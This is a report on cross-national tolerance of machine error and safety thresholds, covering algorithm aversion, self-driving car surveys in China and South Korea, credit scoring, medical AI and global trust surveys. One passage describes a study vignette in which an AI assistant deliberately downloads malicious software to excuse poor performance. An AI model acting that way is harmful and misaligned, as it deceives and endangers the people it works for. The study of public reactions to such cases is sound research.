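# How much machine error different countries tolerate, and whether one safety threshold can serve them all

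## What tolerated error and a safety threshold mean

People usually expect a machine to make some mistakes, but how many they will accept varies by task and, surveys suggest, by country. Differences between countries are a problem because companies sell the same AI system in dozens of countries, and international bodies try to set one level of safety for all of them. *Tolerated error* is the rate or severity of mistakes that people say, or show by their choices, they will accept from a system. A *safety threshold* is the limit set by a regulator or standard, which may be stricter or looser than what the public tolerates.

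In 2026, for example, Denmark and Sweden took different positions on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, which steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes while a driver supervises. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration proposed voting against approval across the European Union until Tesla switched off "Speed Offset", a function that lets the car break the speed limit, according to trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026). The driver chooses how far above the detected limit the car may go, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Svensk myndighed er skeptisk over for Teslas førersystem* (2026). Denmark's road traffic agency knew about the function but provisionally approved the software in June. It reasoned that FSD only assists the driver, who remains fully responsible for the driving and for keeping to the limit, B.T. reported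 in *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026).

The dispute has since narrowed. In November the Dutch vehicle authority approved cutting the permitted speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026), so the Swedish letter concerned an earlier version. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) lists Denmark but not Sweden. EU member states may vote on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

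The two agencies can hardly have been arguing about the crash rate, because Tesla's European data did not yield one. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the company's studies for a Reuters investigation, Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They found that Tesla had tens or hundreds of thousands of miles with FSD to set against hundreds of millions driven by hand, too few for a comparison. But suppose better data arrived and showed exactly the same crash rate on both sides of the border. Danish and Swedish officials could still disagree, and neither would have to be wrong about the facts. (Whether ordinary Danes and Swedes differ in the same way is another matter. An agency's letter is weak evidence about a public.)

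### Benchmarks, thresholds and preferences

The *human benchmark* is how well people do the same task, used as the standard for judging the machine. *Delegation* means letting a machine make or carry out a decision rather than taking its advice. FSD is hard to classify because the driver delegates the steering but keeps the responsibility. An *automated driving system*, which does all the driving under stated conditions, is a clearer case of delegation.

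A threshold can take two forms. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed rate of harm. Take a limit of 10 deaths per 100 million hours of driving, and a fleet that drives 200 million hours a year (all the figures here are invented for the arithmetic):

10 ÷ 100 million × 200 million = 20 deaths a year.

A *relative threshold* compares the machine with people, as in "four times as safe as human drivers", which is the kind of demand that surveys about self-driving cars often turn up. If human drivers cause 40 deaths per 100 million hours, the machine may cause

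40 ÷ 4 = 10 deaths per 100 million hours.

The two rules agree only in that country. Where human drivers cause 120 deaths per 100 million hours, "four times as safe" permits 30, while the fixed limit of 10 requires a machine to be twelve times as safe as the local drivers. A single relative threshold therefore permits a higher death rate in countries where human drivers are more dangerous, and a single absolute threshold requires a larger improvement there.

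Researchers learn what people tolerate either by asking them, which gives a *stated preference*, or by watching what they choose, which gives a *revealed preference*. Surveys can collect stated preferences cheaply in thirty countries at once, but respondents give up nothing by answering. People do give something up when they make a real choice, though researchers then have to interpret what the choice shows about their tolerance.

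In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the right to use the tool themselves, with 50 cents to win if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, each use would be worth an average of 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. People bid well below the first figure and only a little below the second. We can't tell from the bids alone whether they punished the better tool heavily for its single failure, doubted their own skill at writing instructions for it, or disliked gambling.

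### Trusting a machine, using it, accepting its mistakes

Trust, use and tolerance are different things, though surveys and headlines often treat them as one. Trust is an expectation about how the machine will perform. Use is behaviour that depends on price, convenience and whether there is any alternative. Tolerance is a judgement that a certain amount of failure is acceptable. Someone who relies on a hospital's scheduling software every day because the hospital offers nothing else may expect little of it and find its errors intolerable. A passenger may think a robotaxi is very safe and still believe it should never have been allowed to hit anyone.

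Some experimental evidence suggests that the first two can differ. Anthis and colleagues varied whether the tool failed at simple diagrams or complicated ones. Failing at the simple ones lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them but had no significant effect on what they bid. Both differences were small, so this is only weak evidence. The gap is clearer in the experiments that introduced the term "algorithm aversion", where most people who were equally confident in a statistical model and a human forecaster bet on the human.

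### Why machine errors often cost more

Those experiments produced the central finding in this subject, that people often punish a machine's mistakes more than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of 206 to 1,036 people each. In three, participants predicted how well business students had done, using their application files. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before the forecasts that counted for money, participants in four of the studies saw the model's results, a human's, both or neither, while everyone in the remaining study saw both. Each participant then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus.

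The model was more accurate throughout, with human forecasters making 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model win. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in the human was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen the human's, which was not a statistically significant drop. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that allowed the comparison, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one.

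People still penalized a machine for errors they saw it make when its error rate was about half the human rate, so the threshold for avoiding that penalty must be stricter. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that some margin over human performance must be enough, since people would presumably choose a model they had seen get everything right, but they did not find how large that margin is. Nobody was hurt in these studies, and a bad guess about airline passengers is much less serious than a crash.

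Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave all of them the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. The measure was "weight on advice":

(final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

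Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, is advised 163 and moves to 152 has gone 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. Participants gave advice that average weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's, but only 0.30 when the same number was labelled as people's. The averages were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the romance result, and the researchers expected the reverse, which suggests that algorithm aversion had become widely accepted on rather narrow evidence.

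The results mostly fit together. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and Logg and colleagues observe that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen any results, also tended to pick the model. So people may favour a machine at first and turn against it when they see it err. Two findings fit less well. Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after it had made an error, and in their own work the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own judgement. The difference between attitudes before and after seeing errors matters a good deal when comparing countries, because a survey taken where few people have seen a robotaxi stall at a junction probably measures the initial attitude, while one taken in a city full of robotaxis measures something closer to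 the later one.

The term itself needs some care. Strictly, algorithm aversion means preferring a human judgement to a machine's even when the machine does at least as well. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that writers also apply it where nobody knows which is better, and even where the human is better, in which case the aversion looks like good sense. They count "asymmetrical forgiveness", the harsher reaction to a machine's error, as only one of five causes. Among the others are the wish to keep control and the belief that experts know things an algorithm cannot. A country could therefore score high on aversion without being any less forgiving of mistakes. (Whether people are right to ask more of machines is a separate, ethical question.)

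### One system's error and the reputation of the rest

One machine's error seems to lower people's opinion of other machines, whereas one bad driver does not usually lower their opinion of human drivers in general. In 13 experiments on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes, Longoni and colleagues found that people generalized from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one official's failure to other officials. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), by Dai, Wang and colleagues, reports the same asymmetry in four experiments and attributes it to a belief that AI is inflexible and does not learn from its errors. That belief would explain the pattern, though it is doubtful as a description of current systems, which developers often retrain and update.

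The evidence on moral wrongdoing is more mixed. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told American participants about an assistant, human or AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with about 720 people, the AI's misdeed lowered opinions of chatbot assistants in general and the human's lowered opinions of human assistants in general, with no significant difference between the two effects. A difference appeared only in the second study, with 684 people, where the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The AI's misdeed lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's had no such effect on opinions of humans. This may be partly due to the breadth of the category, since "all humans" includes the person answering the question.

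If error does generalize in this way, tolerated error for one product depends partly on how other products perform. The public may become less forgiving of a company with a good record because of a competitor's crash, possibly in another country.

### Where the asymmetry weakens or reverses

César Hidalgo and his co-authors showed more than 6,000 Americans scenarios in which either a person or a machine did something with a bad result. Half the participants saw only people and half only machines, so nobody compared the two directly. Hidalgo reports in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* that when a car swerved round a falling tree and ran over a pedestrian, participants judged the action more harmful and more immoral if the car was driving itself. In a scenario where a town was not evacuated before a tsunami, they judged the machine's action negatively and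 the same action by a human positively.

In cases of unfairness, by contrast, people judged humans slightly more harshly than machines that did the same thing, such as plagiarizing song lyrics or screening job applicants with a bias. Hidalgo's explanation is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A human who fails at a rescue gets credit for good intentions and a machine does not, while a biased hiring decision suggests that the human had bad intentions.

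Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation when a risky decision ended in harm, apparently because they looked for a person to hold responsible. But people who blame a machine less may not tolerate its errors more, since they can hold the manufacturer responsible and still want the machine off the road.

Most participants in this research whose nationality is clear were American. The asymmetry is reasonably well established for certain tasks in the United States, but its size, and even its direction, may be different in Japan or Nigeria.

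### Whose values make a risk tolerable

*Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is guidance from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, for anyone drafting a standard that touches on safety. It defines *tolerable risk* as a "level of risk" that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013) preserves the 1999 wording, which differs only in using "risk which is accepted". Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, an engineer cannot establish that a product is safe by measurement alone, because how much risk is tolerable depends on social values.

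Besides society's values, ISO/IEC list what is technically achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose and cost-effectiveness. They also call for a review of the tolerable level as technology improves. But the guide refers to "society" in the singular without specifying which one. It says warnings should be in the official language of the country where people will use the product, but gives no similar country-specific instruction for the level of risk.

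Whose values "society" refers to hardly matters for a national standard, but an international one has to settle it. "Society" might mean the people among whom the product operates, in which case the same car software, with the same crash rate, could be safe in Denmark and unsafe in Sweden. It might also mean whatever the national bodies on the drafting committee can agree on, or the values of the most cautious country, which would then apply everywhere. A committee that writes "10 deaths per 100 million hours" into a worldwide standard has chosen one set of values for everybody, even if no member raised the question. If it writes "four times as safe as human drivers" instead, the limit will be loosest in the countries where driving is already deadliest, whether or not people there accept that.

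## Surveys that ask for an acceptable rate of error

A committee that wanted to base its limit on public opinion would find little data. Researchers mostly ask people whether they trust a machine or would use it, and rarely how many mistakes they would accept from it. The few surveys that produce a number cover car crashes, credit scores, medical diagnoses and the risks of AI in general. The surveys on car crashes provide comparable answers from China and South Korea.

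### Getting a ratio without asking for one

People asked how many times safer a self-driving car should be will probably name a round number. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) avoided that question in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* They surveyed 499 people, all residents of Tianjin according to Tech Wire Asia's *How safe is ‘safe enough’ for self-driving cars?*, and randomly gave about half of them questions about human-driven cars and the other half the same questions about self-driving ones, so no participant compared the two.

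In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020), participants first read statistics on road injuries and deaths for the world, their own country and the United States. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars and learned that these would provide all daily transport in the future. Everyone then rated eight death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

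Acceptance falls as the death rate rises, and it falls by roughly the same number of percentage points for each tenfold rise. The researchers therefore fitted a logarithmic curve for each kind of car. The South Korean curves for deaths are:

human-driven: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(death rate) − 0.891

self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(death rate) − 0.752

Solving each equation for a share of 0.5 gives the death rate that half the group would accept, which is about 100 deaths per 10 million people a year for human-driven cars and 22 for self-driving cars. These participants therefore implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be about 4.6 times as safe as human-driven ones.

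Liu, Yang and Xu used this method in the original Chinese survey to arrive at "four to five times as safe". But they also reported that half of the respondents wanted the risk from self-driving cars to be about a hundred times lower than the estimated risk on the roads at the time.

### China and South Korea

Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and analysed the results alongside the Chinese ones. In both countries, interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and paid them to answer. The researchers dropped responses that looked careless, which left 549 South Koreans and 499 Chinese. The table gives the results for fatal crashes, converted to deaths per 10 million people a year.

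| Share of group accepting | South Korea, human-driven | South Korea, self-driving | Ratio | China, human-driven | China, self-driving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 530 | 180 | 3.0 | 270 | 81 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 230 | 63 | 3.7 | 75 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 100 | 22 | 4.6 | 21 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 45 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 20 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 0.98 | 8.7 | 0.48 | 0.075 | 6.4 |

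The two samples nearly agree on the relative threshold for deaths. The average ratio is 5.5 for South Korea and 4.7 for China. It is just over 4 in both countries if we leave out the last two rows, where some of the rates are below 1 in the table's units, the lowest value participants rated.

The South Korean and Chinese participants differed on the absolute death rate they would accept. Half of the South Koreans accepted 22 deaths per 10 million people a year from self-driving cars, while half of the Chinese accepted 5, a ratio of more than four to one. The ratio was slightly larger for human-driven cars, at 100 to 21. Because the Chinese participants were stricter about road deaths whoever was driving, the absolute gap is weak evidence of how the two countries regard machines.

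Both groups also set limits far below their countries' actual road death rates. Liu, Wang and Vincent put the actual rate at 850 per 10 million in South Korea, from police figures, and at 1,880 in China, from a World Health Organization estimate. The South Korean rate was more than 8 times what half the sample would accept from human drivers and 38 times what half would accept from self-driving cars. For China the multiples were about 90 and 376. China had the more dangerous roads but the stricter stated limits, the opposite of what one would expect if people simply got used to danger.

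Hardly anyone in either country gives up road travel because of these death rates. The researchers' explanation is that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need the benefits of cars. That seems right, and it means the stated limits are closer to what people hope for than to the point at which they would refuse the technology. The scoring also pushes the limits down, since someone who finds a death rate "hard to accept" may still tolerate it.

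### What "four to five times as safe" refers to

The headline ratio of one fifth compares respondents' stated limit for deaths from self-driving cars with their stated limit for deaths from human drivers, which is far below the actual death rate. A fifth of the actual rate would be 170 deaths per 10 million people in South Korea and 376 in China. According to the fitted curves, only about 30% of the South Korean respondents and 20% of the Chinese respondents would have accepted those rates from self-driving cars.

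Liu, Wang and Vincent tested the ratio against ordinary driving, though only in South Korea. They told 120 young people, recruited in the same way as an earlier group of students, about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. These participants rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale, while the earlier group had rated it at 4.62 for a taxi driver of average safety. The two groups reported similar trust and willingness to ride, but the self-driving taxi still caused more fear.

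This result is consistent with a ratio of five but doesn't show that five is the minimum. When the self-driving taxi was only as safe as the average driver, it scored 4.01, compared with 4.57 for the human. A taxi twice as safe, which nobody tested, might also have closed this small gap.

The researchers treat a safety improvement of four to five times over current traffic as a possible boundary of what the public would tolerate, and an improvement of dozens or hundreds of times as "broadly acceptable". They say their scheme is not meant for immediate use in regulation.

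### How solid the fourfold gap is

The curves are fairly flat, so a modest difference in opinion corresponds to a large difference in accepted death rates. Half of the South Koreans accepted 22 deaths per 10 million from self-driving cars, and at that rate the Chinese curve shows about 40% acceptance. The same answers therefore make the Chinese respondents four times stricter, measured by death rate, or ten percentage points less accepting. The gap in death rates for self-driving cars also depends on the acceptance level being compared. It is about twofold where 30% accept and thirteenfold where 80% do, although the second figure relies on extrapolation.

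People who struggle with very small probabilities make this worse. Someone who sees little difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million will rate both the same. Enough such answers flatten the curve and inflate any ratio read from it. For self-driving cars, each tenfold rise in deaths lowered acceptance by about 17 percentage points in China and about 22 in South Korea, so the Chinese curve is flatter. Some of the apparent Chinese strictness could be indifference to the exact number. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that poor numeracy may have affected their curves.

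The pattern is also specific to deaths, so it doesn't show that relative thresholds are generally more consistent between countries than absolute ones. For injuries, half of the South Koreans accepted 24 per million people a year from self-driving cars and half of the Chinese accepted 19, which is nearly the same absolute limit. The relative thresholds differed more, with average ratios of 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, the average ratio was 3.5 in both countries.

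Neither sample was representative, and the two differed in age and in familiarity with self-driving cars. About 18% of the South Korean sample was 50 or older, compared with about 5% of the Chinese sample, and more of the Chinese respondents had already heard of self-driving cars (roughly 90%, compared with 75%). Random assignment makes the comparison between human and machine drivers within each country fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't make the comparison between countries any more reliable.

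A further pair of experiments in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that the two countries consistently differ in the risk they accept. The researchers asked 292 Chinese students and 273 South Korean students how acceptable the risk of a taxi ride was with an average human driver or an equally safe self-driving car. This time the Chinese students gave the higher ratings, 5.44 for the human driver and 4.71 for the self-driving car, against 4.57 and 4.01 in South Korea. The two results can both be true, since the Chinese students answered online and the South Koreans in person, and rating a risk is different from naming an acceptable death rate. But a robust national difference should appear in both results. Both did show less tolerance of risk from the machine than from a human driver, and in each country lower trust in the self-driving car statistically accounted for much of that gap.

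Finally, the numbers on the questionnaire may have influenced the answers. Participants had just read their own country's death statistics, and the death rate was higher in China. If people anchor on such figures, this should have raised the Chinese limits, and the true gap would be even wider. But a shocking figure might equally make people stricter. Everyone also saw the same eight death rates, and people who spread their answers across whatever list they are given will produce similar curves in any country.

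### Which human driver?

American data suggest that part of the demand for extra safety is not specific to machines. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a national sample how much safer than the average driver a ride would have to be, at a minimum, for them to accept it. Half of the 1,745 people in the analysis answered about a self-driving car and half about a human working for a company such as Uber. The scale ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents), so "four times as safe" is 75%.

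Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, but they also wanted a human driver to be much safer than average. A preference for the human was statistically clear only when the car or driver was 75% or 90% safer than average. Much of the extra safety people want from a self-driving car seems to be what they would want from any stranger driving them.

The median respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer. If this overconfidence varies between countries, the safety thresholds people set relative to human drivers will vary too, even where people feel the same about machines.

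Specialists may use yet another human benchmark. In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% said that an AI used to support diagnosis must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist. A threshold of "as good as a human" therefore needs to specify which human it means.

### Credit scores, reoffending and job applicants in Germany

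*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) has the best sample in this group of studies, but it covers only Germany. Interviewers questioned a representative household panel of 3,086 people in person about four tasks: predicting who will fail to repay a debt, which offenders will commit another crime, which applicants suit a job and which insured people live healthily.

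The wording avoided small probabilities. For credit scoring, interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and estimate how many of them Schufa, the German credit agency, would wrongly assess as solvent. They then asked how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. A second pair of questions asked about solvent people wrongly assessed as insolvent.

On average, people expected about 20 to 30 errors per 100 and accepted 5 to 7. Existing systems do not come near the accepted rate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Schufa reports an accuracy of 0.81, and independent studies put COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, at 0.68. Many respondents overestimated the accuracy of each system, including 61% for COMPAS.

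For every task except credit scoring, half of the respondents answered about a computer program and half about a human expert. The two groups did not differ consistently in how many errors they would accept, though respondents were somewhat stricter with the program when it assessed job applicants. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from programs, whereas younger people accepted about four more from programs. These results are very different from the fourfold or fivefold penalty for self-driving cars. Fear of a crash may explain the contrast, or Germans may differ from Chinese and South Koreans, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

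What an error rate of 5 to 7% permits depends on how common the problem is. Rebitschek and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 German consumers, of whom 21 default within a year. At the error rates people accepted, the system would catch 20 of the 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who pay. About three-quarters of the people it flagged would then be creditworthy. Suppose that in another country 100 in 1,000 default. The same error rates would produce about 95 correct flags and 53 wrong ones, so about a third of those flagged would be creditworthy. People in two countries could therefore accept the same error rate but be agreeing to quite different treatment of borrowers.

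The German answers have an anchoring problem of their own, because interviewers always asked for the expected number of errors before the acceptable number. People who expected more errors also accepted more. They may have been realistic, or they may have adjusted downwards from the figure they had just given.

### Medical errors in Sweden and Denmark

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire sent by post in 2025 to random samples of 500 Swedish physicians and 500 other adults. Respondents read how well humans do at a task and said how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or to refer unnecessarily. In one example, a nurse assessing patients with chest pain correctly refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. The physicians wanted the AI to catch 95, and the other adults wanted it to catch all 100.

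Both groups were much less demanding about false alarms. The nurse would refer 66 of 100 patients who did not need it, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50. The physicians therefore wanted the AI to make about a third as many misses as the nurse and about three-quarters as many false alarms. The public wanted no misses at all, an absolute threshold that can't be expressed as a multiple of human performance. That threshold is easy to meet on its own, because a system that declares everyone sick will never miss a serious disease, as Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. Only 31% of the public sample replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

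Danish hospital staff gave more moderate figures. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled their co-workers at a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI system misread its first patient's knee X-ray. The 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans and 6.8% from AI, which makes the relative threshold about 1.7. Their limit for humans was realistic, since earlier research had found human error rates of 10–14% on a similar task. The AI's error rate in a previous test was 13%, about twice the rate they would accept from AI.

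The Danish respondents were hospital employees judging a knee complaint that is not life-threatening, while the Swedish respondents were judging possible heart attacks. Their answers therefore do not show that Danes tolerate more error than Swedes.

### An aviation standard for AI in Australia

The broadest demand comes from an Australian survey of 933 people that asked about AI in general. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts aviation's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, and its toll at about 150 deaths a year. He compares this with expert forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, and concludes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher.

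This is convincing evidence that respondents want strict safety, but it is hard to use as a threshold. A flight is a natural unit of exposure, and AI has no equivalent. The unit might be a conversation, a medical scan or a year of everybody's life. Most respondents were presumably thinking of airlines' general reputation for safety, not a rate of 1 in 30 million. The forecasts also describe a small chance of an enormous disaster, while the aviation figure describes a low, steady rate of accidents, so the multiple of 4,000 depends heavily on how one converts the first into the second.

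Some other questions made people weigh safety against something they might want. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This shows only that they would wait for a lower risk, not that they would tolerate a 0.5% risk, which is 150,000 times the risk of a flight.

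The aviation question would also be a poor way to compare countries, because 94% of respondents in one country gave the same answer. If 90% of Brazilians and 96% of Japanese gave that answer too, we would learn almost nothing about the failure rates on which they disagree.

### Why there is so little to compare

Newer research covers more countries but seldom measures how much error people would tolerate. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) studied licensed drivers in 17 countries and measured whether they intend to use a car that drives itself under some conditions. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, recruited people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but asked them how important accuracy was without defining it, and did not compare the countries. *Community Driving-Safety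 Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reports that research on self-driving cars usually measures general favourability or intention to adopt, with no comparison to human drivers.

One partial exception is *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022). Its survey asked 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States how safe self-driving vehicles should be, among other questions, but the report is mainly about the British answers. The gap is wider still in medicine. The Swedish team wrote in the introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* that it knew of no earlier survey, in any country, that had asked a nationally representative random sample for the minimum performance it would accept from medical AI.

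The driving figures are also getting old. The Chinese answers were published by 2019 and the American ones by 2021, before robotaxis were common. Liu, Wang and Vincent point out that their participants had no chance to try a self-driving car and suggest repeating the survey with people who have. People often turn against an algorithm after watching it err, so riders might set stricter limits than the people surveyed in Tianjin's malls and parks. But a few hundred uneventful trips could just as well lead riders to set looser ones.

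## Surveys of trust and delegation in many countries

Few surveys ask what rate of error people would accept. Surveys about trust, fear and delegation cover up to 47 countries at a time and show large national differences, but it is much less clear that these differences reflect attitudes to mistakes.

### Willingness to let an AI diagnose, teach and advise

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring delegation. The researchers analysed an online survey of adults in 35 countries, which Ithra, a Saudi cultural centre, ran with the research company PSB Insights in July and August 2023. They kept the 30,994 respondents who had completed at least half of the questions. Each had rated four statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers counted "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree"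 as willingness to delegate.

| Role | Statement | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Would use "an AI generated companion to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Would use an AI service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
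| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the most willing countries, and France, Sweden and Britain among the least. Most countries were closer together than these extremes. For the AI doctor, the standard deviation was 12 points, so about two-thirds of countries lie between 33% and 57% if the distribution is roughly normal.

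The wording may partly explain the order of the roles. A "minor" problem and "day-to-day tasks" are less serious than a diagnosis, and the researchers acknowledge that some people probably took "companion" to mean a practical assistant and others an intimate companion.

Yankouskaya and colleagues then adjusted for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. This removed about 28% of the variance between countries, but a gap of nearly 30 percentage points remained between the most and least willing countries. They conclude that national context itself influences willingness. That may be right, but their model left out education and employment, so part of the gap could come from differences in who answered the survey in each country.

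Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness. For an AI doctor, predicted willingness was 30.4% among people one standard deviation below average in trust and 54.5% among those one standard deviation above. (The method section describes higher scores as lower trust, which contradicts the scale's labels and is presumably a slip.) The question, "To what extent do you trust information you see online?", didn't mention AI. People who generally believe what they read online probably also expect an online doctor to be right.

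### Fear of AI in six occupations

The countries rank differently when people are asked about fear. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were among the two most feared roles in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17.

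The researchers checked whether chance could produce national differences of this size. They built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. Depending on the occupation, the variance between countries' averages was 1.0 to 4.2 for the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 for the real ones. Sampling error therefore can't explain the differences, but the test doesn't rule out that people in different countries use the scale differently.

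Dong and colleagues propose that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human traits the job needs. They tested this in three steps:

1. Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of each job should be, from 0 to 100.
2. They watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each of the eight traits.
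3. The researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential equalled or exceeded the requirement, which gave each person a score from 0 to 8 for each job.

Suppose someone thinks a judge needs to score 95 for fairness and 40 for warmth, and rates AI at 70 for fairness and 45 for warmth. AI then meets the requirement for warmth but not for fairness. The model predicts that people fear AI less when it meets more of their requirements.

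The score did predict people's fears, but it explained only 0.4% of the variation between individuals. It explained 40% when the researchers used the average for each job in each country, partly because averaging removes differences between individuals. Because the model gives each country its own baseline of fear, that 40% mostly reflects differences between jobs, such as why a country fears AI judges more than AI journalists, rather than why Indians report more fear than Japanese people. The explained share fell to 15% once the researchers gave each job its own baseline as well. The expected relation did not appear in China, Japan or Turkey, and the model typically underestimated the fear of AI judges.

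A patient who objects to an AI doctor because it can't be sincere may keep objecting however few diagnoses it gets wrong. Some national differences in resistance to AI may therefore have nothing to do with error rates, and no safety threshold would remove those differences.

### Countries that trust AI most and least

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) has the widest coverage. The University of Melbourne team, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. The share willing to trust AI was 79% in Nigeria and 25–28% in Finland and Japan. It averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, under the International Monetary Fund's classification. There were exceptions in both groups. More than half of respondents in the advanced economies of Norway,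 Spain, Israel and Singapore were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% in Poland, which is classified as emerging.

Other recent surveys find a similar regional pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by a Stanford University institute that draws on several international surveys from 2024 to 2026, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the polling company's fourth annual survey of attitudes to AI, 52% of people across 30 countries were excited about products that use AI and 53% said AI made them nervous. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have felt both. Because a country can be both enthusiastic and worried, ranking countries by only one of these feelings is misleading.

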